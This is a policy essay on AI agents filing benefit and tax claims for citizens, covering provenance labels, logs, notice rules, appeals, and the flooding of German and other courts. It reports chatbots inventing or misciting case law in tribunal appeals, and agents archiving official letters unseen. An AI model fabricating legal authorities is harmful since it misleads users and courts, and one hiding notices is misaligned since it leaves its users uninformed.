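When the claim arrives, the benefit office should be able to see that an agent prepared it. A useful label would name the product, its version and its provider, and list the facts the citizen confirmed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists "unclear provenance" as a failure, meaning that people can't tell where information came from or whether a human checked it. Officials have the same difficulty with an unlabelled claim. The version matters because a provider may introduce a fault in one update and remove it in the next. Caputo wants public bodies to keep version records for their own AI, and they would need such records for citizens'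 agents too.

People will hide an agent's involvement if disclosing it gets them worse treatment. The First-tier Tribunal's *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) concerned a taxpayer whose accountants would neither confirm nor deny that they had used AI to write his argument. The judge counted this as a failure to cooperate, but she observed that when flaws turn up in a document written with AI, readers treat the rest of it "with great caution". That is sensible for one flawed document. If officials took the same attitude to every claim labelled as prepared by an agent, people who disclosed their use of an agent would wait longer than those who hid it. A public body should therefore promise not to delay or investigate a claim merely because an agent prepared it, and reserve closer checks for claims prepared with products that have a known fault.

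The citizen should get a copy as well, preferably a short receipt with the deciding facts and instructions for correcting them. It should go somewhere that the citizen checks and the agent doesn't manage.

A log would record more than the receipt does. For the parent, one entry might show a payslip for £600 covering two weeks, the figure 600 in a box for monthly earnings, and an approval screen that stayed open for four seconds. This entry would be the best evidence the parent could have that the agent failed to convert the figure to a monthly amount, but it would also be evidence that the parent barely looked at the approval screen.

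Each possible holder of the log has a drawback. The provider may delete it, go bankrupt or prefer that nobody sees it. If the benefit office held the logs, it could search thousands of them for fraud it had no prior reason to suspect. A citizen might lose the file or edit it. The citizen and the provider could each keep a full copy, while the office receives the label and a digital fingerprint, a short value computed from the log that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The provider should have to keep its copy for as long as the office can demand repayment.

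The log might also include the citizen's conversation with the agent. A parent may have asked, "What happens if I don't mention my partner?" and then reported the partner correctly. Out of context, the question looks like evidence of a planned fraud. HMRC can already require third parties to hand over documents it reasonably needs to check someone's tax, if the taxpayer agrees or a tribunal approves. Legal privilege probably wouldn't protect the conversation, since the UK Supreme Court refused in 2013 to extend it to tax advice from accountants.

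It would be fairer to separate the record of a filing's sources, figures and approvals from the record of the citizen's conversation with the agent. The citizen and officials could both see the first whenever they disagreed about the filing, but officials could read the conversation only with a tribunal's permission and specific grounds to suspect fraud. If the provider failed to keep a log, officials should not hold that against the citizen.

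### Letters that software reads first

American law on official notice starts with *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust* (1950). A New York bank managed a pooled fund for 113 trusts and asked a court to approve its accounts, which would stop the beneficiaries from later challenging how it had handled their money. The bank notified the beneficiaries only through a newspaper advertisement. The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough for people whose addresses the bank knew, because "process which is a mere gesture is not due process". Whoever gives notice must use a method that someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might reasonably choose.

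In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that when a state learns that its letter warning of a tax sale has failed to reach the owner, it must take further reasonable steps if practicable. These could include sending ordinary mail or putting a notice on the door. Gary Jones had moved out of his house in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the property tax had gone unpaid. The state sent a certified letter to the house warning that it could sell the property, and a second letter two years later. The post office returned both as unclaimed. The state then sold the house, worth about $80,000, for $21,042.15.

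The state does not have to prove that anyone read its notice. In *Dusenbery v. United States* (2002), the US Supreme Court accepted a certified letter to a prison as adequate notice to a prisoner who said he never received it.

A government body does not always have to write to the person concerned. Under agency law, notice to an agent with authority to receive it counts as notice to the principal, even if the agent never passes it on. Shirley Irwin, whom the Veterans' Administration had dismissed, had 30 days to sue after receiving a letter from the federal body that handles discrimination complaints. The letter reached his lawyer's office while the lawyer was abroad. Irwin sued 29 days after he learned of the letter, but 44 days after it reached the office. In *Irwin v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (1990), the Supreme Court held that he was too late.

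British tribunals are similarly strict about advisers. In *Katib* (2019), which HMRC relied on against Elden, the Upper Tribunal said that greater incompetence by an adviser could not improve the client's chances of bringing a late appeal. In *Tajinder Pawar v The Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs* (2025), the Upper Tribunal found no mistake in how the lower tribunal had attributed an adviser's failure to the taxpayer, and dismissed his late appeal. Elden's accountants denied receiving one of HMRC's emails, but the judge found that it had reached their server.

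Suppose the benefit office sends the parent a letter showing monthly earnings of £600, and the AI agent opens it, finds that it matches the claim and files it away. If the law treated the software as the parent's legal agent, the office would have notified the parent when the software received the letter. The result is probably the same if the law treats the software as a tool, because the letter arrived at the parent's own address and the parent chose the tool that filed it.

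The parent's best argument would come from *Jones*. If the office's website records that the letter was opened at 3.12 a.m. and archived within a second, the office has reason to suspect that no human has seen it. The office could reply that an archived letter, unlike a returned one, does not prove that notice has failed, since many agents will summarise the letter for their users. No court appears to have decided the point. The office has the better case for routine letters, but its case is weaker if officials know that a particular product has been hiding demands for money from its users. Agency law has a comparable exception, under which notice to an agent does not bind the principal if the sender knows the agent is acting against the principal's interests.

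Public bodies could act before a court settles this by sending any letter that starts a deadline, demands money or alleges dishonesty to the person as well as the agent. If a paper letter costs £1.50, sending 100,000 would cost £150,000, about the same as 39 debts of £3,850. A more serious objection is that some people use an agent precisely because official letters frighten them, and they may not open this one either. They should be able to name a relative or adviser to receive a second copy. The letter should state the disputed fact and the deadline in its opening lines.

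### Correcting the claim and pausing the debt

A citizen who discovers a mistake should be able to report it without risking a penalty. American tax law already allows something close to this. A taxpayer who files a corrected return before the IRS contacts them about an examination generally avoids the 20% penalty on the amount they corrected, unless the original return was fraudulent.

For agent filings, a correction period might run for 60 days from the receipt and restart when the provider announces a fault. People could abuse this by letting an agent overclaim and correcting the error only if they became nervous, so the rule should exclude anyone who knew about the error when the agent filed. The honest parent would still have to repay the money, but would owe £770 instead of £3,850 if they corrected the £600 after two months.

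Universal Credit's rules usually give claimants less time to correct an underpayment than the department has to correct an overpayment. A claimant who received too little because their own agent overstated their wages normally has one month to ask the department to revise the decision, or up to 13 months with a good reason for the delay. The department can revise a decision at any time if a mistake about the facts gave the claimant too much. Claimants have no time limit when the department caused the error, but only if nobody outside it contributed, and a claimant's own software would count as an outside contribution. A fair correction period would give citizens as long to recover money as the state has.

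While the parent disputes the debt, the office should stop collecting it. British taxpayers who appeal against an income tax assessment can already ask to postpone paying the disputed amount. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Social Security Administration must offer an oral hearing before it starts recovering money from someone who has asked for a waiver. It does not have to offer one to someone who disputes only the sum. A waiver depends partly on whether the person was at fault, and the Court thought written statements were a poor way to distinguish "a genuine hard luck story from a fabricated tall tale".

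The pause costs the state little. If the appeal takes eight months, postponing repayment of £3,850 costs about £103 at 4% interest. Some people will appeal only to gain time, and agents will make that easier. A tribunal could let collection resume if the appellant gave no arguable reason, but it should first consider the reason given.

The citizen also needs access to a human official who can change the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists "handoff failure", in which an attempt to transfer a problem to a human doesn't restore human control. Being transferred to a call-centre worker who can see only the £600, and can't change it, would be an example. The official needs the log, the payslip and the power to stop recovery the same day. A public body that can't provide such an official for every query should at least do so when someone disputes a fact or faces an accusation.

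### Appeals that cite invented cases

People who appeal without a lawyer have begun to use AI to write their arguments, and tribunals are finding invented cases in them. *AI at the tax tribunal* (Cattell, 2026) describes three cases, including an early British example, *Harber v HMRC* (2023). Felicity Harber was appealing against a penalty for not telling HMRC about capital gains tax she owed on a property. She submitted summaries of nine decisions in which taxpayers with similar excuses had won, but none of the decisions existed. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them, and asked how the tribunal could know that HMRC's own cases were genuine. She had not realised that anyone can look up judgments online. The tribunal accepted that she had acted innocently, but she lost her appeal.

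An appeal written with AI can also mislead by citing real cases. In *Bodrul Zzaman v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), before the First-tier Tribunal, a taxpayer disputing a charge on child benefit used AI to write his case. The decisions he cited existed but did not support his argument, and one of them held that retrospective legislation, which he was challenging, could be lawful.

The tribunals have mostly been lenient with people who had no legal training. Marc Gunnarsson cited three invented decisions in a dispute over £12,918 of coronavirus support (Scottish Legal News, *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*). The Upper Tribunal said he was not "highly culpable" (*HMRC v Gunnarsson final decision*). He was short of time and may not have understood that the cases were fictitious. But the tribunal warned that people without lawyers are still responsible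 for the accuracy of whatever they submit.

A more practical danger is that an agent's confident letter may lead its user to think they have answered the tribunal when they haven't. In the First-tier Tribunal case *Omar Rafique v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), HMRC was pursuing Rafique for £51,203.07. In February 2025 he sent HMRC a long email full of legal argument and unreliable citations, which blamed an outside agent for some missing information but left the agent's name blank. In May a judge ordered him to send copies of the decisions he was challenging and answer a list of questions about them. He replied in July with two more emails of the same kind, one with blanks for the dates. The tribunal found that AI had written the emails and that Rafique had not checked them. It refused to reinstate his appeal because he had never supplied the documents, not because he had used AI, and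 it warned him that citing fabricated law is contempt of court.

Elden had almost £189,000 of capital gains tax at stake, but he didn't write the argument filed with the tribunal in his name. His accountants had summarised one case as a warning against striking out appeals (ending them without a full hearing), when it was about penalties for employers who filed late. They defended their summaries before withdrawing some of them. The judge refused to strike out Elden's appeal, but for the main hearing she required a signed statement from him, or from anyone who had contributed to the argument, confirming what they had checked. Tribunals could ask the same of people who use agents, as long as the form is short and explains where to look up a case.

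By October 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed 2,184 rulings on AI-invented material, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that people without lawyers accounted for most of the American cases. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported that at least 24 such litigants have had to pay a financial sanction since mid-2023. The list can't show how often AI helped someone make a good argument, because courts don't issue rulings about that. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen both "better pleadings" and invented cases from people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

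Providers could prevent much of this. Tribunal decisions are public, so an agent can look up every case before it files an appeal and remove any it can't find. Checking that a real case supports the argument is harder, and a provider that can't do it reliably should have its agent leave case law out. Most benefit appeals depend on facts, so evidence such as a payslip would help the parent more than a precedent.

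### One fault in 10,000 filings

Suppose an update makes an agent misread a benefit rule, and 10,000 families each receive £600 less than they should. If 5% of them appeal and all of those win, 500 families recover £300,000. The other 9,500 families lose £5.7 million between them. Most don't know that anything is wrong, and others may decide that £600 isn't worth the trouble. The tribunal sees 500 separate disputes, and deciding them all correctly would do nothing for the families who didn't appeal.

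A successful appeal can help other claimants less than they might expect. Under the Social Security Act 1998, when a tribunal rules that the Department for Work and Pensions has misread the law, the old reading generally still applies to other claimants for the period before the ruling. Parliament wanted to limit the cost of test cases, but the rule also benefits the department when few people challenge its mistakes.

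Governments can correct claims as a group, as Michigan did when it reversed about 44,000 fraud findings. Britain has done the same for underpayments. From 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions moved people from older incapacity benefits to Employment and Support Allowance, and often failed to check whether they also qualified for an income-related top-up. It eventually reviewed about 600,000 cases and by mid-2021 had paid £613 million to about 118,000 people, or roughly £5,200 each. At first it refused to pay arrears from before October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling on the issue. It agreed to pay them in 2018, after a charity, the Child Poverty Action Group, took it to court.

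Reviewing an agent's fault could be much quicker if filings were labelled. The provider would identify the faulty version and list the claims it had prepared. The benefit office would check a sample, suspend any debts and penalties that depended on the fault, and recalculate the awards. Where it lacked a fact, it could ask each family one question instead of demanding a new claim. It would then write to everyone with the old figure, the new one and a way to object. People need a way to object because some will have already corrected the error by hand.

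The office can pay underpaid families automatically. Overpayments need more care, because a group correction could turn 9,500 unnoticed errors into debts. The office should correct future payments at once, but decide in two stages whether to recover past overpayments. Everyone who used the faulty version probably saw the same approval screen, so a tribunal could first decide, in a single ruling, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the mistake. Officials would then need to review individual cases only for people who saw something different, knew about the error or would suffer hardship if they had to repay.

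Neither the provider nor the benefit office can be relied on to start this process alone. The provider usually learns of a fault first, but reporting it may bring thousands of claims for compensation. The office has much less reason to look for underpayments than for overpayments. American carmakers face a similar conflict of interest, and the law requires them to report a safety defect to the regulator within five working days of identifying it. Providers of filing agents should have a comparable duty, with a fine for concealment.

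Tribunals, ombudsmen and advice charities should also be able to request a group review, since they are likely to hear from the people a provider has overlooked. An independent reviewer could then order one if, say, 20 corrected claims pointed to the same version of an agent. Occasionally the errors would turn out to be a coincidence, and the reviewer would have checked a sample unnecessarily. In the example, corrections for only 20 of the 500 families who appealed would be enough to start recovering money for the other 9,500.

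## Mass filing by agents and the capacity to hear appeals

When the faulty update cost 10,000 families £600 each, only 500 appealed. If each family's agent had noticed the error and written an appeal, far fewer would have lost money, but the tribunal would have received 20 times as many cases. Anyone with an unrelated appeal, such as the parent disputing the £3,850, would have waited behind those cases.

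Much smaller increases also cause delay. Suppose a tribunal has 10,000 cases pending and both receives and decides 1,000 a month, so a new appeal takes ten months. If filings rise by 15%, it will have 11,800 cases pending after a year, and the wait will be nearly 12 months. If longer letters also add 10% to the time each case takes, the tribunal can decide only 909 cases a month, and the wait will be just over 14 months. By the time their appeal was decided, a parent wrongly refused £385 a month would be owed about £1,540 more than if the wait had stayed at ten months.

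### The study of agentic flooding

Schmitz and colleagues call it *agentic flooding* when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search.

The search for examples covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax and the courts. A language model with web access suggested 2,288 candidate services. A service was included only if AI could plausibly make filing easier, demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation, and officials or another credible source had attributed the change to AI. Of the candidates, 84 met all three conditions. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of these cases, and only outside sources, such as news organisations or legal publications, did so in the other 26.

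Because of the third test, the study partly measures what officials notice. A judge can recognise a chatbot's style in a 60-page letter, but a benefit office can't recognise it in a form field that holds only a number. Schmitz and colleagues accept that their data cannot show how common flooding is or whether AI caused any of the surges. They have yearly volumes for only 25 cases, and some of those volumes began rising before ChatGPT appeared.

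In 87% of the cases, AI contributed legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce, and people nearly always submitted it by hand. Requests became longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. The strain so far has been moderate. According to the paper, the risk will probably be greatest where a successful filing is worth a lot of money and a difficult process previously deterred people, as with tax returns and court claims.

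### German social courts

Germany has separate social courts for disputes about benefits and social insurance. People make an urgent application to these courts when they need a provisional order and can't wait for a full ruling. Urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, rose by 55% in 2025, and AI explains only part of the rise, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement from the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. Ordinary claims in the state rose by only 9.3%, to 66,308, which was still fewer than in 2021 (Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026)). Schmitz and colleagues overstate the rise when they write that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% increase in caseload to AI.

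The social court in Duisburg, in the same state, received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up from 705. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) names AI as a major cause, since many applicants had no lawyer and increasingly used free chatbots to write to the court. In disputes about Germany's basic income benefit, urgent applications rose by 45% and ordinary claims by 1%. A general increase in hardship would probably have raised both, though it could have raised urgent applications more, because people in hardship are less able to wait. Chatbots may have steered people towards the urgent procedure. The judges' association reports that chatbots sometimes recommend it to people who haven't yet claimed the benefit.

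In Hesse, the total number of new cases rose by 19% in 2025 and was 46% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), a report from the state's social appeal court, describes very long submissions that often misstate the facts. When a judge asks a question, people may reply late and incompletely with another long AI-written letter, and they trust the AI's view of the law more than the court's. In August the president of the Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases could block the justice system (Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

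Other things changed at the same time. Jobcentres, which pay the basic income benefit, cut people's payments about 461,400 times in 2025, 25% more than the year before (Rast (2026), in *Sanktionsregime gegen Arme und Kranke*). The Hessian court also points to rising living costs and new benefit rules. In May the federal government told parliament that it had no reliable figures showing a recent increase in AI-written submissions (Bundesregierung's *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026)). People don't label such submissions, so the courts' estimates rest largely on judges' impressions.

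There is little sign yet that ordinary claimants wait longer. The average duration fell from 14.8 months to 13.65 in Duisburg and rose from 20 to 20.7 in Hesse. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 31.4% of the claims that ended in 2025 had taken less than six months, up from 28.6% (Justiz NRW, *Dauer der Verfahren*, 2026). But these figures cover only finished cases, so they can improve if courts deal with simple new claims quickly while difficult old ones wait. North Rhine-Westphalia's courts finished 5% fewer claims in 2025, and the number pending rose by 4.3% after falling for four years.

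### Dutch valuations and Australian information requests

Dutch councils value every home each year for tax purposes, and owners can object free of charge. Schmitz and colleagues count these objections among their more serious cases. AI can't be the whole explanation, because companies were already filing objections in bulk before ChatGPT. Owners paid these companies nothing, and when an objection succeeded, the company kept the council's contribution to the cost of professional help. Since 2024 the law has reduced this payment and sent it to the owner instead. Companies now have less reason to file weak objections, and owners can still object free of charge, but some may find it harder to get help with a good case.

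Australia abolished its application fee for freedom of information requests in 2010. In 2025 the government proposed bringing it back, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Opposition parties objected. The proposal exempted people requesting their own personal information, so someone disputing a benefit debt could still have obtained their file for free, but a journalist looking for the legal advice behind a scheme like Robodebt would have had to pay.

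### Good cases, weak cases and the wrong procedure

Some people who now file appeals had good cases all along. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a British consultant on digital government, describes asking an agent whether the council tax band for his house was fair. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours'. He went no further, but reckoned that the agent could have researched, written and submitted an appeal for about 12p. The appeal might have failed, but the difference seems worth checking.

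Germans filed about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports from a study of access to social rights that between a quarter and a third of those completed that year led to at least a partial correction, and that in about half of these the jobcentre had made a mistake or neglected something. VdK (2026), a German welfare association, notes that new social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, and blames the fall partly on slow and inefficient courts putting people off. Some of the recent increase may therefore come from people who would once have given up.

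The extra cases don't seem much weaker than the old ones. In Saxony, people won at least partly in 24.42% of urgent cases decided by court order in 2025, compared with 26.05% in 2024 (Medienservice Sachsen). If the number of these decisions had risen by half and the older kind of case had kept its success rate, the additional cases would have succeeded about 21% of the time. This estimate is rough because courts decided a larger share of urgent cases by order in 2025 and the mix of cases may have changed.

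Success rates also hide people who are entitled to money but asked for it in the wrong place. If a chatbot sends someone to court before they have claimed from the jobcentre, or doesn't mention that they must first register as unemployed, the judge will probably reject the application. The rejection counts as a failure in the statistics, but the person may need the benefit as much as anyone who won.

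### Effort as a filter

The best argument for requiring some effort to appeal is that people know things about their own cases that officials don't. Someone who has to spend an afternoon on an appeal probably won't bother if they expect to lose. But when filing costs 12p, a 1% chance of winning £600 is worth £6, so it makes sense to file a case that will almost certainly fail. The tribunal bears nearly all the cost. The Hessian court similarly says that because its procedure is free, people have no financial reason to drop hopeless or even absurd claims.

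But requiring effort also screens out people who lack time, education or good health. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The closures particularly discouraged people with little education, who needed the money but could not manage the extra work.

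AI agents weaken the argument further. A long form still deters people who fill it in by hand but no longer deters those whose agents complete it, so a public body that lengthens its forms to slow down agents will mostly slow down people without them.

### Fees

The Hessian court suggests reconsidering free access to the social courts. Other German courts charge fees and give legal aid to people who can't afford them. The court adds that fees would raise lawyers' pay, so more lawyers would take these cases and talk clients out of hopeless ones. Even with legal aid, fees would keep out people just above the limit for it and people who can't manage the application.

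Germany's Basic Law guarantees access to a court to anyone whose rights the state has violated, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows only proportionate restrictions that leave the essence of the right intact. A modest fee with exemptions can meet these conditions, but Britain's employment tribunal fees did not. From 2013 the government charged up to £1,200 for a claim, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share that succeeded also fell, so the fees had not deterred mainly weak claims. In *UNISON* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held the fees unlawful because some people could not reasonably afford them and they made small claims pointless. A £100 fee to challenge the parent's £50 penalty would make that challenge pointless too.

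American law is more permissive. In *Ortwein v. Schwab* (1973), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that Oregon could charge welfare recipients $25 for court review of a cut in their benefits. The recipients had already had a hearing before officials.

A charge for misuse is easier to defend than a general fee because it affects far fewer people and gives them a chance to stop. German social courts can already make someone pay costs if they persist with an abusive case after a judge has warned them. Such a charge still needs care when a chatbot has convinced someone that they are right. *Klagen vor Arbeitsgerichten* (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, 2026) reports that German labour courts, where claimants can face costs, have also had more claims and longer proceedings, and that some claimants who relied on AI have faced unexpected costs.

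### Limits and identity checks

Rate limits suit information requests better than appeals. A person can usually spread out requests for documents, but someone who receives a wrong benefit decision every month needs to challenge each one. A yearly limit per person would leave some of those decisions without an appeal, which would probably make the limit unlawful. A limit of one open appeal per decision would stop duplicates while still letting people challenge every decision. Limits on each sender are also risky, because an advice charity may file for hundreds of clients and people at a library share an internet address. When the Japanese authorities blocked addresses during a public consultation, as Schmitz and colleagues report, people lost a chance to comment, but people blocked from appealing could lose their income.

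Length limits address overlong filings, which fees and rate limits do not. One German social court case can include a letter of more than 4,000 pages. Courts elsewhere commonly set length limits, and American federal appeals courts generally allow 13,000 words for a main brief. Such limits are most likely to harm people who have complicated medical histories or can't summarise their case. The limit should therefore apply to argument and not to evidence, and the court should accept an overlong appeal as filed on time and then ask for a shorter version. Rejecting it outright could deprive someone of their right to appeal because their agent wrote too much. The president of North Rhine-Westphalia's social appeal court, Jens Blüggel, has asked people for simple applications and more dialogue (ntv's *Sags doch einfach!* (2026)).

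Identity checks can stop a stranger from filing in someone's name and help a public body find duplicates, but they don't filter out weak cases from real claimants. German jobcentres refuse to recognise online objections from people who haven't signed in with BundID, the federal identity account, because they consider it uncertain who wrote them, according to Berliner Arbeitslosenzentrum's *Jobcenter digital in der Beratungspraxis* (2026). Some jobcentres have also stopped accepting faxes and ordinary emails, while registering online is almost impossible for some people with no digital experience (agab's *Digitales JobCenter* (2026)). An identity check is much easier to justify if people can still object on paper or in person. If the office doubts who sent an objection, it can ask the person and keep the original filing date once they confirm.

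### More staff and automated triage

Hiring more judges and officials does not exclude anyone or conflict with the right of appeal. It is expensive and slow, but staff shortages can increase the caseload per judge as much as new filings do. Duisburg's cases rose by 13% in 2025, but cases per full-time judge rose by 21% because the court had the equivalent of 29.4 full-time judges instead of 31.3. North Rhine-Westphalia's draft budget for 2025 allocated €136.4 million to its social courts, about 0.13% of state spending. If costs grew in proportion, 15% more capacity would cost about €20 million a year.

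Legal advice would also help. A lawyer can tell clients that they have no case or that they need to go to the jobcentre first, whereas a filing fee discourages them without telling them which problem they have. Sell reports that the German state pays lawyers €42 for advising someone on a low income and €102 for representing them against a public body, and that Harald Thomé of the claimants' association Tacheles wants these payments at least doubled.

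Courts could also use software to sort cases. The Hessian court suggests using it to register cases, check income and assets, summarise long submissions and verify citations. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools. A summary could leave out the one sentence that matters, especially if the submission is badly written or describes an unusual problem. German judges must consider what the parties submit, and the federal government maintains that a human must make and answer for the final decision. Software may therefore put cases in order or flag a missing document, but it should not dismiss an appeal. It would be sensible for staff to regularly read a random sample of the cases it ranks lowest.

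### Simpler rules

Loosemore thinks governments should clarify their rules instead of putting up new obstacles to citizens' agents, because the resulting contest would harm both sides. Clear rules let people, or their agents, see before filing whether they have a case, but they can also be harsher, since officials lose some of the discretion that helps people in unusual circumstances. A German government commission has proposed combining the main tax-funded benefits into a single system with two kinds of office, one for people who can work and one for those who can't (VdK (2026)). This would probably reduce disputes in the long run, but the Hessian court expects planned reforms to bring more cases at first, while judges work out what the new rules mean.

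Changes to the filing process can come sooner. The judges' association wants an online service that helps people make court applications, and Frankfurt's social court has begun testing one in which people explain their case to a member of staff by video. Either service could include the question "Have you already applied to the jobcentre?" before a case begins. This would redirect people whom a chatbot had sent to the wrong place, as long as staff could still accept the application if the person insisted.

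Public bodies can also reduce appeals by making fewer mistakes. If the German success rates applied to all the roughly 500,000 objections, about 64,000 to 85,000 a year would succeed because of official errors. Correct decisions would have made those objections unnecessary without restricting anyone's right to object.
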